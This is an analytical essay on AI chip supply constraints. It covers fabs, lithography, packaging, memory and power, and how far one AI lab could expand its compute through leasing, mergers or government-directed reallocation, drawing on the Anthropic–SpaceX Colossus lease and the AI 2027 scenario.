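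TSMC also announced an extra 3 nm fab in Tainan, with volume production due in the first half of 2028. That would be 14 to 20 months after the announcement, much less than the four to five years Epoch AI allows for a new leading-edge fab. TSMC may have begun work before it told investors, and it already makes 3 nm chips in Tainan, so it has trained staff and a working process. The fab would also take a long time to reach full output after volume production begins. Even so, if it opens on time, Epoch AI's estimate will look too long for a manufacturer building a type of fab it has built before.

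Until then, TSMC has to get more output from its existing lines. Chiam and colleagues expected it to run its 3 nm lines above their nominal capacity in the second half of 2026 and to move some manufacturing steps to other fabs. It is also converting 5 nm equipment to support 3 nm production, according to *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心* (周, 2026). The 3 nm generation's share of TSMC's revenue grew from 25 percent in the first quarter of 2026 to 33 percent in the third. These measures are faster than building new fabs, but TSMC can convert each machine only once.

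Elon Musk's companies Tesla and SpaceX plan a chip factory called Terafab. Wei confirmed that TSMC was discussing whether it could use some of the capacity, but insisted that TSMC would have to run any such factory itself. Under that arrangement, Musk's companies could pay for the building but would still depend on TSMC to make the chips.

#### Lithography machines

The finest chip layers require ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines. ASML shipped 44 of its standard EUV systems in 2025 and planned about 65 for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). Two more increases of 30 percent would bring output to about 85 in 2027 and 110 in 2028, though ASML has not committed to the second.

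ASML expects even this to fall short of demand in both years. Its customers are increasingly ordering for 2028, and some have asked about 2029 and 2030. A chipmaker that orders in late 2026 could therefore wait longer than the 12 to 18 months that Edelman and Ho assumed. Memory makers accounted for 46 percent of ASML's equipment sales in the third quarter of 2026, so TSMC is competing with companies such as SK hynix for a limited supply of machines.

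AI compute can, for now, grow 2.6-fold a year while output grows 30 percent, because old machines stay in use as new ones arrive, AI takes a larger share of the wafers, and each new generation of chips provides more compute per wafer. ASML can also speed up machines that chipmakers already own. Its next EUV model will process up to 260 wafers an hour, 13 percent more than the current model's 230, without extra cleanroom space.

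### Advanced packaging

Packaging is the easiest of the three stages to expand. TSMC can add a packaging line much faster than it can build a fab, because packaging machines take up to eight months to arrive, compared with three to six in the past. Other companies can also do some of the packaging. Nvidia has used Amkor, an American packaging firm, and Google and Amazon are adopting Intel's rival process, EMIB, to different degrees.

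In June 2025 the Taiwanese trade publication DIGITIMES thought chip-packaging shortages were unlikely in 2026, partly because it expected American export restrictions to reduce sales of AI chips to China just as TSMC and others were adding capacity. A year later, investors still put the gap between demand and supply at about 20 percent and expected it to narrow to 10 percent by the end of 2026, according to TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026).

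The forecast was wrong about demand, because TSMC built more capacity than DIGITIMES had predicted. Analysts measure packaging capacity in wafers a month, and their estimates differ a good deal. The last row of the table comes from Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia, Chipmakers Face Higher Costs?* (2026).

| Estimate reported by | Date | TSMC capacity in 2026 | TSMC capacity in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIGITIMES | June 2025 | 88,000 | Not given |
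| TrendForce | June 2026 | 120,000–140,000 | Over 60 percent growth |
| Tom's Hardware | October 2026 | Over 106,000 | 227,000 |
| Asianet Newsable | October 2026 | Over 130,000 | 200,000 |

Accounts of how tight packaging was in 2026 also differ. Chiam and colleagues described it as easing in March. Wang (2026), in *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*, reported that Wei called TSMC's capacity "extremely tight" in July. By October, TSMC was reportedly considering a price increase of up to 20 percent.

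These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Chiam and colleagues point out that TSMC plans its packaging capacity around the number of 3 nm wafers it can make, to avoid having packaging lines sit idle. Packaging can therefore be fully booked without being the stage that limits output. If another company suddenly supplied more wafers, packaging could become the limit again.

Testing may be the next bottleneck. Blackwell chips reportedly take three to four times as long to test as the previous generation, and Rubin chips could take up to seven times as long. Nvidia's suppliers therefore need more testing machines to maintain the same output.

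### High-bandwidth memory

The dies in an HBM stack are DRAM, the working memory found in every computer, but HBM uses about three times as much wafer area per gigabyte as ordinary memory, and so takes up far more factory capacity. Chiam and colleagues expect nearly four times as much with the current generation, HBM4. New AI chips also carry more HBM. Rubin has 50 percent more than the first Blackwell chips, and Rubin Ultra should have about four times as much as Rubin.

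Mediafax's *Cererea pentru cipurile AI este de două ori mai mare decât oferta* (2026) cites the bank Nomura's estimate that SK Hynix has almost half the market for high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Bernstein analysts think Samsung overtook SK Hynix in HBM revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Whichever company leads, buyers have at most two other suppliers.

In late October 2026, SK Hynix said it expects demand for memory to exceed supply through 2030, because memory is difficult to manufacture and new factories take a long time to build (SK hynix, 2026). Customers wanted more than twice as much high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as the company could supply. Its M15X factory should reach full capacity by the end of 2026, and the first phase at Yongin should enter full operation in 2027.

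SK Hynix has tried to shorten the delay while limiting how much it spends before orders arrive. It is building factory shells ahead of schedule but will open the cleanrooms in stages and install machines only as orders require, according to 권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"*. Having the shells ready shortens the lead time if demand rises unexpectedly. The company still depends on ASML and other toolmakers to deliver the machines, and it will want evidence of demand before paying for them.

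Some customers have responded by asking for shorter stacks, with 8 memory dies instead of 12. *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026) mentions reports that Nvidia is one of them. Twenty-four dies make two tall stacks or three short ones, so in the Blackwell example, six million tall stacks would become nine million short ones, enough to use all two million processor dies. Nvidia could then finish a third more chips, each with a third less memory. The chips would have the same peak speed, so the count in H100e would rise by a third, but some work would run more slowly or need more chips.

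### How buyers reserve capacity

TSMC asks customers how many wafers they will need each quarter, plans its production, and then tells each customer how many it will get. Customers pay about six months before manufacturing starts, and fabrication and packaging take another four to six months, according to Culpium's *TSMC's N2 Node is Almost Booked Out for the Next Two Years* (2026). A chip designer may therefore have to decide how many wafers to order a year before delivery. As of early 2026, TSMC had nearly filled its large allotments for the next two years on its newer 2 nm generation.

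Nvidia, Broadcom and other designers reserve the wafers, and most AI labs or their cloud providers buy finished chips from them. Zuhair's *NVIDIA Alone Has TSMC’s Advanced Packaging Lines Booked for Several Years Ahead* cites a DigiTimes report that Nvidia booked 800,000 to 850,000 packaging wafers for 2026, more than half of TSMC's capacity. A lab that wants more chips quickly would therefore do better to ask Nvidia, which can choose among its customers, than to ask TSMC.

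Google and Amazon can avoid depending on Nvidia because Google designs its own TPUs with Broadcom and Amazon's Annapurna Labs designs Trainium. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, September 2026) reported that Annapurna had gained more 3 nm capacity, though Nvidia and Apple still dominated TSMC's advanced production. Epoch AI notes that Meta and Microsoft make far fewer of their own chips than Google and Amazon. OpenAI's first chip, made with Broadcom, has just begun to ship, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*.

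The largest deals commit capacity years ahead. City AM's *Broadcom tightens grip on AI infrastructure with Anthropic, Google deal* (2026) reports that Anthropic arranged in 2026 to use about 3.5 GW of TPUs from 2027. Broadcom is working with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone on more than 20 GW for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028.

Memory contracts now run even longer. SK Hynix has signed agreements with 14 major customers, typically for five years, that cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. Prices follow the market within an agreed range, and customers pay deposits, which they presumably lose if they don't buy. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are reportedly seeking long-term supplies of server memory from SK Hynix and Samsung, and some buyers want contracts that last until 2035, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029*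 (2026).

### Taking wafers from phones

AI companies have grown faster than TSMC's total output partly because phone makers are giving up capacity. Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI processors and the other chips AI servers need will use just under 60 percent of 3 nm wafers in 2026 and 86 percent in 2027.

If total 3 nm output stayed the same, this change would give AI about 1.43 times as many wafers. After that, AI could gain only another factor of 1.16, even if TSMC made no other 3 nm chips. To keep the world's stock growing at its recent rate, producers need to make about 2.6 times as many H100e each year as the year before. In 2027, displacing other customers could provide a factor of 1.43, and new capacity and better chips would have to provide the remaining factor of 1.8. From 2028, new capacity and better chips would have to provide nearly all of the increase.

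Some phone makers had already planned to move to 2 nm, so AI companies can try to displace them there as well. But there too, they can gain wafers this way only until AI chips take all of them. Apple, the first 2 nm customer and one of TSMC's two largest customers in 2025, may be harder to displace than a maker of cheap phones.

Memory has a similar reserve. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a 25 percent fall in shipments of phones, PCs and other consumer devices would free enough ordinary memory to equal nearly 80 percent of 2026 HBM demand. Because HBM needs three to four times as much wafer area as ordinary memory, factories that switched over would make only 20 to 27 percent more HBM. Memory makers may not want to switch, since ordinary memory had become about as profitable as HBM at contract prices, or more so. They had also planned for a 10 to 15 percent fall in shipments.

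Chip shipments have still grown quickly. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, up 65 percent from the quarter before, according to Epoch AI. The average chip was also about 20 percent faster, so the combined computing power of the TPUs shipped doubled to the equivalent of 2 million H100s. If the world's stock of AI computing power kept growing 2.6-fold a year from the equivalent of 15 million H100s in January, those TPUs made up nearly a third of that quarter's increase.

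If Broadcom ordered on the schedule that Culpium describes, it committed to most of those wafers in the second half of 2025, so the expansion was less sudden than it may look from outside. The doubling shows how much a buyer can obtain by ordering early, but not that a company can double output a few months after deciding to.

### Whether a leader could outbid everyone

A lab that makes a breakthrough and will pay almost anything for more chips would still have difficulty getting them, because other customers have already reserved the wafers. TSMC accepts rush orders, called hot lots, at a large premium, but doesn't guarantee them. It is also considering higher prices for customers who want more than their allotment, which could raise some costs by as much as 25 percent.

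The phone estimates suggest that if TSMC moved 25% of the 3 nm wafers it makes for phones in 2026 to AI chips, it could make about 1.5 million of Google's seventh-generation TPUs or 700,000 Rubin chips. That is nearly six months of TPU shipments at the recent pace, and more than twice the computing power of Colossus 2. A lab that won the bidding for all of this capacity would have a large advantage.

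The chips would take four to six months to make, even if TSMC agreed at once and Apple and the others gave up wafers they had paid for. The lab would also need memory for every chip. At roughly 1,000 watts each, 1.5 million chips would draw 1.5 GW, and the rest of the servers, the network and the cooling would bring the facility to about 3.7 GW, roughly what Anthropic expected to have in 2026. The lab could conceivably get the chips, the memory or the power, but getting all three within half a year seems very unlikely.

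Memory would probably be the hardest component to obtain. SK Hynix has already settled the amounts and prices of its HBM for 2027, so a new bidder would have to wait for 2028 or persuade another customer to sell its allotment. Later supply is not fully committed. Signed long-term agreements cover only somewhat more than half of capacity in 2027 and 2028, and the claim that memory is "sold out through 2029" includes demand still under negotiation. A lab willing to pay double could displace buyers who haven't signed.

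The contracts are therefore a strong barrier for about a year and a weaker one after two or three. The deposits mainly protect SK Hynix against customers who change their minds, and wouldn't necessarily stop it from accepting a better offer. It would still have other reasons to refuse, because it will want its cloud customers' orders when the shortage ends, and it says it reviews customers' finances before planning capacity for them. Nvidia has similar reasons to keep several large customers.

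### Export controls

Governments can change who gets chips faster than any bidder can. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and export rules prevent Chinese factories from buying ASML's EUV machines. Chinese companies therefore depend heavily on Huawei, whose chips come from older production lines.

Huawei's Horinger site had an estimated 81,000 H100e in November 2026, with 170 MW for its computing equipment, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). Epoch AI put this at 7 percent of Colossus 2's computing power, but its later estimate for Colossus 2 would make it about 5.5 percent. Colossus 2 also gets about 2.5 times as much computing power from each megawatt. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will double its electrical power by early 2028 but reach only 141,000 H100e, less than 4 percent of its projection for Meta's Hyperion site at about the same time.

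One site is weak evidence about a whole country, but production figures support the same conclusion. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028, because Chinese memory production is growing. Over the same period, Nvidia's computing power per gigabyte of memory should rise from nearly three times Huawei's to nine times. Multiplying the two ratios gives Nvidia roughly 200 times as much computing power as Huawei in 2026 and 100 times as much in 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as it gets from Chinese suppliers in 2028, it would produce only about 11 percent as much computing power as Nvidia.

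The controls keep this gap open only while governments maintain them. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, the Council on Foreign Relations argues against letting Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China. It calculates that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than its own factories could make until 2028 or 2029. An H200 has about the same peak speed as an H100, so three million of them would have twice the compute of Colossus 2.

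A government can therefore change a country's share of compute with a licensing decision, while a new fab would take years to do the same. The chips would still have to be made, and the H200 needs HBM and packaging, though not 3 nm wafers. Chiam and colleagues report that Nvidia went to Amkor to package H200s for China when it learned it would get export licenses. Zuhair notes that Nvidia's packaging reservations at TSMC had not included these orders.

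A government that wanted its own leading company to pull ahead could use export controls to hold foreign rivals back. But the controls wouldn't increase chip production, and they wouldn't give the company an advantage over domestic competitors, who can buy the same chips.

### Whether chips or power will be scarcer

SK Hynix expects the memory shortage to last through 2030, which suggests that chips will remain the main constraint. 董 reports that the company's finance chief, Kim Woo-hyun, told investors the large cloud companies' spending would grow more than 60 percent in 2027, while their secured power would more than double. If the power figure covers everything they have running, and chips keep doing 1.4 times as much work per watt each year, that power would support about 2.8 times as much computing. This is slightly more than the recent 2.6-fold growth rate, so power wouldn't hold the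 industry back in 2027.

However, SK Hynix sells memory and benefits when customers believe they must sign early. "Secured" power may also include sites still waiting for turbines or a grid connection. Tom Brown of Anthropic was still blaming a shortage of power and labor in September 2026. A contributor to the forum discussion *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* expects power to become a more serious problem for the United States after 2030. By then, China might have learned to make its own EUV machines, and it wouldn't face the same limit on power. This is one person's guess, and it depends on a manufacturing breakthrough whose timing nobody can predict.

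The evidence from order books is somewhat stronger for power becoming scarce again, perhaps as early as 2028. By the end of that year, the fabs in Arizona, Tainan and Japan and the memory factory at Yongin should all be producing, and packaging capacity should have about doubled. But new buyers of GE Vernova's turbines have to wait until 2031. Chips look like the tighter constraint through 2027. After that, which is tighter depends on how much power the cloud companies have actually secured. If power runs short, chips will start to pile up in warehouses, and companies that arranged electricity early could buy chips that their competitors lacked the power to run.

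## How fast one company can take hardware from others

A company that faces a wait of a year or more for new chips can try to get chips that others are already running. It might rent them, buy the business that uses them, or have a government take them on its behalf. How much it could gain depends on how many chips the others have and how willing they are to give them up.

### Who uses the world's AI chips

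In September 2026, Epoch AI published estimates of how much compute five American labs were using at the end of 2025. xAI is now called SpaceXAI. The evidence in the last column comes from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) and its earlier work on the same labs.

| Lab | Central estimate, December 2025 | 90 percent interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million H100e | 1.25–2.19 million | OpenAI's own power figures |
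| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's chip stock and a rough guess at DeepMind's part of it |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | A power figure from an OpenAI memo |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's chip stock and a rough guess at the lab's part of it |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | The two Colossus sites |

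These figures cover the chips a lab uses, whoever owns them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their hardware from cloud companies. Google owns more AI chips than any other company, but about half of its AI computing goes to its cloud business, and DeepMind shares the rest with search, advertising and other products. Epoch AI's central estimate is that DeepMind gets 46 percent of what Google has running. Meta needs a large part of its chips to choose the posts and ads people see on Facebook and Instagram.

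It isn't always clear which company's total a chip belongs in. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models in its own products, using perhaps up to a quarter as much compute as OpenAI has. Epoch AI leaves those chips out of OpenAI's total because OpenAI did not pay for them and counted only 20 percent of the sales as revenue. It includes in Anthropic's total the chips that cloud companies use to run Anthropic's models for their customers, because Anthropic pays for them and counts all the sales as revenue.

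The central estimates also make the ranking look more certain than it is. DeepMind could easily have been ahead of OpenAI. Anthropic's figure depends on what a competitor told investors about the company. Anthropic's cloud bill for 2025 was also only 42 percent of OpenAI's, which seems low for a company with about three-quarters as much power. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for it, since it uses many of Amazon's cheaper Trainium chips.

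Epoch AI's estimates end in December 2025. For 2026, the best guide is the companies' contracts and spending. Anthropic's record is the most detailed because it published a share prospectus in autumn 2026.

### Anthropic's shortage in 2026

Anthropic had planned for revenue and usage to grow tenfold in a year. In the first quarter of 2026, they grew at an 80-fold annualized rate, Dario Amodei told a developer conference in May, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic*.

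Tenfold growth in a year is about 1.8-fold growth per quarter, and 80-fold growth in a year is threefold per quarter. By the end of March, demand was therefore about 1.7 times what Anthropic had planned for, and had reached the level the company expected in late June. Anthropic had booked most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so being wrong by less than three months caused a serious shortage.

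Anthropic rationed its computing capacity. Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026) describes strict caps on customer usage and a move toward charging by usage. Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* (2026) reports that frequent outages drove some business customers to competitors.

In April, Anthropic signed for several more gigawatts from Amazon and Google. But Amazon promised just under 1 GW by the end of 2026, and the Google chips would not start arriving until 2027. Little capacity was available to rent sooner. Chiam and colleagues had asked every small cloud provider they knew for even a small cluster and found everything taken.

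On May 6, Anthropic announced that it would rent all of Colossus 1 from SpaceX. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* lists more than 300 MW of capacity and over 220,000 Nvidia chips at the site, all available within the month. The same day, Anthropic doubled the five-hour usage limits on Claude Code, its programming tool, and stopped lowering them at busy times.

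SpaceX could offer a working data center of this size because it had too few customers of its own. An analyst at PitchBook told Axios that Grok, xAI's chatbot, had never attracted enough users to fill the site. The Information had reported that the company was getting only 11 percent of the computing its chips could do, though inefficient software may partly explain that. Elon Musk had called Anthropic "evil" three months earlier, but SpaceX was also about to sell shares to the public, and a paying tenant looked much better than a multibillion-dollar write-down.

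#### The terms of the lease

Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for capacity at Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, with lower payments in May and June while the capacity arrived. Either company could end the agreement with 90 days' notice, according to SpaceX's prospectus, as quoted in Willison (2026). Barchart's *The 180-Day Lease Holding Up SpaceX's $2 Trillion IPO* reports that Musk then described the agreement as a 180-day lease, with the 90 days' notice available only after that.

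Anthropic paid a high price to get compute quickly. If the monthly payment covered only the roughly 300,000 H100e at Colossus 1, Anthropic was paying about $5.70 an hour per H100e. The payment also covered a share of Colossus 2, so the true price was lower, but it would still be $2.85 if that share doubled the compute. Large customers had paid around $1.30 to $1.60 on long contracts in August 2025.

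The two companies have since enlarged the deal several times. By November, Anthropic had agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion through 2029. Its spending would reach about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered everything, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. Neither side can leave one part of the deal before January 2027 or the other part before March 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*. After those dates, either side can again leave with 90 days' notice.

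#### Spending and revenue by quarter

Anthropic's accounts show how far its hardware lagged behind its sales. The first-quarter figures are the half-year totals in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* minus the second-quarter figures. For the third quarter, Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that nine-month compute costs rose by $14.4 billion, or 329 percent, which implies a total of about $18.8 billion.

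| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Growth from previous quarter | Compute spending | Growth from previous quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | Not given | $3.4 billion | Not given |
| Second | $11.6 billion | 2.4-fold | $5.6 billion | 1.7-fold |
| Third | $17.0 billion | 1.5-fold | $9.8 billion | 1.8-fold |

Anthropic's revenue grew much faster than its compute spending in the second quarter, but compute spending grew faster in the third. Its compute spending nearly tripled in six months, while chips, memory and power were all scarce. That is hard to reconcile with the strict claim that no company can expand quickly.

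However, higher prices accounted for a good part of the increase. At $1.25 billion a month, the SpaceX lease would have cost $3.75 billion in the third quarter, more than a third of Anthropic's compute bill. Unless the Colossus 2 share was very large, the lease provided far less than a third of Anthropic's compute. Other hardware that arrived that quarter had been on order since 2025.

### How much Colossus 1 added

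The site's 300,000 H100e equal 25 percent of Anthropic's estimated stock in December 2025. Using the ends of Epoch AI's interval, the figure is between 17 and 36 percent. If Anthropic's compute was growing fourfold a year, the lease brought forward about two months of growth:

months gained = 12 × ln(1.25) ÷ ln(4) ≈ 1.9

Anthropic had presumably grown since December, so the relative increase was smaller. At the same fourfold rate, it would have had about 1.9 million H100e by early May, and Colossus 1 would have added about 16 percent, or five to six weeks of growth. Serving customers took less than a third of Anthropic's compute, so if all of Colossus 1 went to that work, it would have raised capacity for it by about half.

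A transfer between competitors also changes their relative position twice, since one gains what the other loses. If company A takes an amount *x* from company B, then

new ratio = (A's compute + *x*) ÷ (B's compute − *x*)

By the December estimates, Anthropic had 1.9 times as much compute as SpaceXAI. Moving 300,000 H100e from SpaceXAI to Anthropic raises the ratio to 4.7, a change no ordinary purchase could make in a month. But SpaceXAI could give up this compute because it was filling Colossus 2, which had nearly 1.5 million H100e by November 2026, and it was already the smallest of the five companies. OpenAI lost nothing, so the same transfer raises Anthropic only from 68 percent of OpenAI's compute to 86 percent.

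If two companies start with the same number of chips, one would have to lease 82 percent of the other's chips to end up with ten times as many as the other. A company that wants to keep competing would not rent out that much. Leasing is therefore most useful for overtaking companies that have already scaled back their ambitions, and least useful against the closest rival.

### How long the labs can outgrow the industry

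OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 18 percent of the AI compute running at the end of 2025, and all five labs used about 38 percent. The rest went to cloud customers, recommendation systems, smaller developers of language models, and AI for areas such as video, biology and robotics. Epoch AI puts all AI compute then running at roughly 16 million H100e, assuming chips take about three months to go from sale to operation.

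Josh You of Epoch AI calls this remainder headroom. While it lasts, a lab can grow faster than the world's production of chips by taking a larger share of them. In his example, the two labs start with 20 percent and quadruple their compute every year while the world's stock triples. Their share then rises by a third each year:

years to reach a given share = ln(target share ÷ starting share) ÷ ln(4 ÷ 3)

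The leading company reaches 40 percent of the world's hardware stock after about two and a half years and 80 percent after almost five. If the world's stock grows only 2.6-fold a year, the company reaches 80 percent after a little over three years. Once it reaches 80 percent, it can grow hardly any faster than the industry.

A lab can use the headroom to grow fast without a faster supply chain, but it is unlikely to gain a sudden lead that way. A tenfold lead requires at least one factor to grow at least 2.15 times, which takes 2.7 years for a lab whose share rises by a third each year. And You expects OpenAI and Anthropic to grow into the headroom together, so most of their gains would come at the expense of everyone else rather than each other. He cites some outside forecasts that had both companies at 5 to 6 GW by the end of 2026.

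The chips that make up this headroom are already in use. Many are under long-term contract, as You himself cautions, and a lab would have to persuade someone to give them up. When he wrote in May 2026, rental prices had risen by about 30 percent since the start of the year.

Cloud companies also have reasons not to sell everything to one customer. According to an article reposted by longform.social, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told shareholders that two large customers had asked for all the 2026 capacity of Graviton, Amazon's general-purpose processor. He said Amazon couldn't agree because other customers needed it. Graviton is not an AI chip, but a cloud company would find it at least as hard to turn away all its other AI customers.

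Capacity sometimes changes hands before it opens. In 2024, according to the PitchBook analyst, OpenAI took over capacity originally meant for Musk. Such a deal leaves a competitor waiting for a replacement, but it moves only the capacity in one contract.

### The most that anyone could take

The table shows how many times larger each lab's compute would be if it took over every AI chip in the world overnight. This is the 16 million H100e running at the end of 2025 divided by what the lab already had. The last column shows the multiple if the lab took only the other four labs' compute.

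| Lab | Gain from taking all the world's compute | Gain from taking the other four labs' compute |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 9.2-fold | 3.5-fold |
| Google DeepMind | 10-fold | 3.9-fold |
| Anthropic | 13-fold | 5.1-fold |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 16-fold | 6.2-fold |
| SpaceXAI | 26-fold | 10-fold |

Even seizing all 16 million H100e in operation worldwide would have given OpenAI slightly less than ten times its own compute. At fourfold growth a year, it would gain as much by waiting 19 months. If chips take six months to start running instead of three, only about 12 million H100e were in operation, and OpenAI's gain falls to sevenfold. If OpenAI's own compute was at the bottom of Epoch AI's interval, its gain from the full 16 million rises to almost 13-fold.

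The bound limits how much faster the winner could work, but not how far ahead of its rivals it could get. A company that took every chip in the world would have no competitors. Taking only some of the chips would still weaken competitors, though less severely, so the loss to rivals can matter more than the gain to the winner.

The possible gain also shrinks as the leader's share of compute grows. A lab with 11 percent of the world's compute can increase its compute ninefold by taking the rest, but one with 40 percent can increase it only 2.5-fold. If OpenAI and Anthropic keep increasing their shares as You expects, taking hardware will become less useful to them each year, at least for speeding up their own research.

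### Owners who take their chips back

A company that rents its hardware could lose it to the owner. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all supply Anthropic while developing their own AI models, and Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its business could suffer if suppliers reduce, reprice or terminate its compute, according to Channel NewsAsia's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals that cannot be canceled* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's Trainium2 chips accounted for about half of Anthropic's power at the end of 2025. One Amazon campus in Indiana held the equivalent of around 470,000 H100 chips, or 40 percent of Anthropic's compute.

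Amazon could therefore have done more damage to Anthropic than any competitor could by building faster. But it had little reason to, since it is one of Anthropic's investors. Anthropic has also since promised to pay Amazon at least $110 billion by 2036. Amazon's own models seem much less developed than Anthropic's, so it might not have had a good use for the chips.

Google has a stronger lab and so more to gain. If it gave DeepMind all the compute it has running, DeepMind's compute would rise about 2.2-fold on Epoch AI's central estimates. But Google would have to abandon its cloud customers and switch off the AI behind search and advertising, which pay for the chips. Taking back only the compute Anthropic rents would be less disruptive, but Google is also an investor in Anthropic, and its other cloud customers would notice.

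Contracts offer some protection. Anthropic and Broadcom can each cancel their TPU equipment leases only if the other defaults. Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft for the capacity it has contracted even if it doesn't use it, but it can end an agreement if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to correct it. A supplier that kept the chips for itself would probably lose that income and face a lawsuit. But the lawsuit might take years, and a supplier that expected to gain a decisive lead could decide to pay the damages later.

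SpaceX will be able to end its lease much more easily. It can give notice when the fixed periods end in January and March 2027 and have its chips back by about the end of April and the end of June, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026). At full delivery, Anthropic will be paying SpaceX $3.1 billion a month, almost as much as Anthropic spent each month on all its compute in the third quarter of 2026. Losing the lease would therefore hurt Anthropic badly, even if the price is high for what it gets.

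In November, an unconfirmed summary of a meeting between Anthropic and analysts circulated on X. According to the summary, the lease would end by mid-2027. Musk replied that SpaceX was willing to take the capacity back but that he expected the opposite. Infobae had found no report of either company giving notice.

This lease is the best evidence that a company can take a lot of hardware within months. Anthropic added a sixth to its compute in a few weeks, and SpaceX could remove a larger amount in 90 days. In both cases the other company knows about the change, and Anthropic would have those 90 days to look for a replacement.

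### Mergers

Buying a competitor brings its staff and models as well as its chips, but a company that merges with one that has less compute will less than double its own. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 2.93 million H100e in December 2025, 1.7 times what OpenAI had alone. If Google bought Anthropic, it would gain fewer chips than Anthropic uses, because Anthropic already runs many of its models on chips that Google owns.

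Regulators would also slow the deal. American law requires companies planning a large merger to notify the government and normally wait 30 days before completing it, and an investigation can add many months. Microsoft needed almost 21 months to complete its purchase of the game company Activision Blizzard, which it announced in January 2022. Nvidia gave up on buying the chip designer Arm after almost 17 months. A merger between two leading AI labs would probably get at least as much attention, and the companies would have to keep operating separately during the review.

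Companies can share compute without merging. xAI agreed to let Cursor, which makes a popular programming tool, use Colossus chips so that the two could develop models together, and SpaceX got an option to buy Cursor as part of the deal. Epoch AI describes this as something between renting out compute and acquiring a company. Two labs that pooled their chips could start work long before regulators would finish reviewing a merger, though a regulator might still challenge the agreement. Perhaps the bigger obstacle is that the labs would have to trust each other with their most valuable secrets.

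### Government consolidation

A government, unlike a company, could take chips from owners who refuse to sell. The best-known description of this is in *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. In one of its two endings, the American president uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the most advanced projects of five companies that trail the fictional leader, OpenBrain, and has most of their compute sold to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute from 20 to 50 percent, which is meant to keep it ahead of China while it slows down to make its AI safer.

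Going from 20 to 50 percent is a 2.5-fold gain. By Epoch AI's December estimates, giving OpenAI the compute of all five labs would have multiplied its compute by 3.5 and brought it to 38 percent of the world's total. To reach 50 percent, the government would have needed to take another 1.9 million H100e from other users, such as the cloud companies' ordinary customers. As the labs' shares grow, less would have to come from those users.

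In the scenario, China consolidates even earlier, with nearly half of the country's AI compute going to a single group of researchers. China's government could probably arrange this faster than the US government could. But it would have much less compute to combine, because export controls and a memory shortage limit what Huawei can make.

The legal basis for forcing such a transfer is doubtful in the United States. Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 mainly to let presidents put defense orders ahead of other work and direct scarce materials and facilities to defense. The act also let them requisition property, but that power lapsed in 1953. Ordering a cloud company to serve one customer first seems closer to the act's purpose than closing four or five businesses and selling their computing capacity to a competitor.

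President Truman seized the country's steel mills in April 1952 without clear authority from Congress, and the Supreme Court ruled against him eight weeks later. But eight weeks is a long time if AI is improving as quickly as it does in the scenario, and a president who acted first might get most of what he wanted before a court stopped him. The government would also owe compensation for property it took, and with hardware worth hundreds of billions of dollars, the amount could be disputed for a long time. Companies that expected to lose might settle, particularly if the government paid well.

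Taking over existing chips is technically easier than building new capacity, because the chips can stay where they are. The operator only has to give a different company access to them, which SpaceX did for Colossus 1 within about a month. Doing this everywhere would take longer. In late 2025, the 13 large American sites that Epoch AI was tracking held only about 15 percent of the AI compute that chipmakers had delivered worldwide, so a government would have to deal with many smaller sites, some of them abroad.

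The leader would also receive chips it has never used. TPUs account for about three-quarters of Google's computing power, while OpenAI has run mostly on Nvidia chips, so OpenAI's engineers would need time to adapt their software before they got good results from TPUs. Anthropic would have an easier time because it already works with TPUs, Trainium and Nvidia chips. Links between distant sites are also far slower than the cables inside one, so twenty linked clusters can't train one model as efficiently as a single site of the same total size. They can run separate experiments or serve customers without that problem.

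By reallocating existing hardware, a determined government could plausibly give its country's leading AI company two to four times as much compute within months and leave domestic competitors with almost none. The company's compute relative to a foreign rival's would rise only two to four times, because the government could not take the rival's chips.

### How the same delays protect a hardware lead

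The lead times that limit a leader's expansion also limit how fast other companies can catch up. In late 2026, a new company with unlimited money but no existing orders would find 2027's memory already sold and would wait years for turbines or a grid connection. If it took three years to match the compute OpenAI had in December 2025, and OpenAI's compute had only doubled each year since that date, OpenAI would by then have more than eight times as much as the new company.

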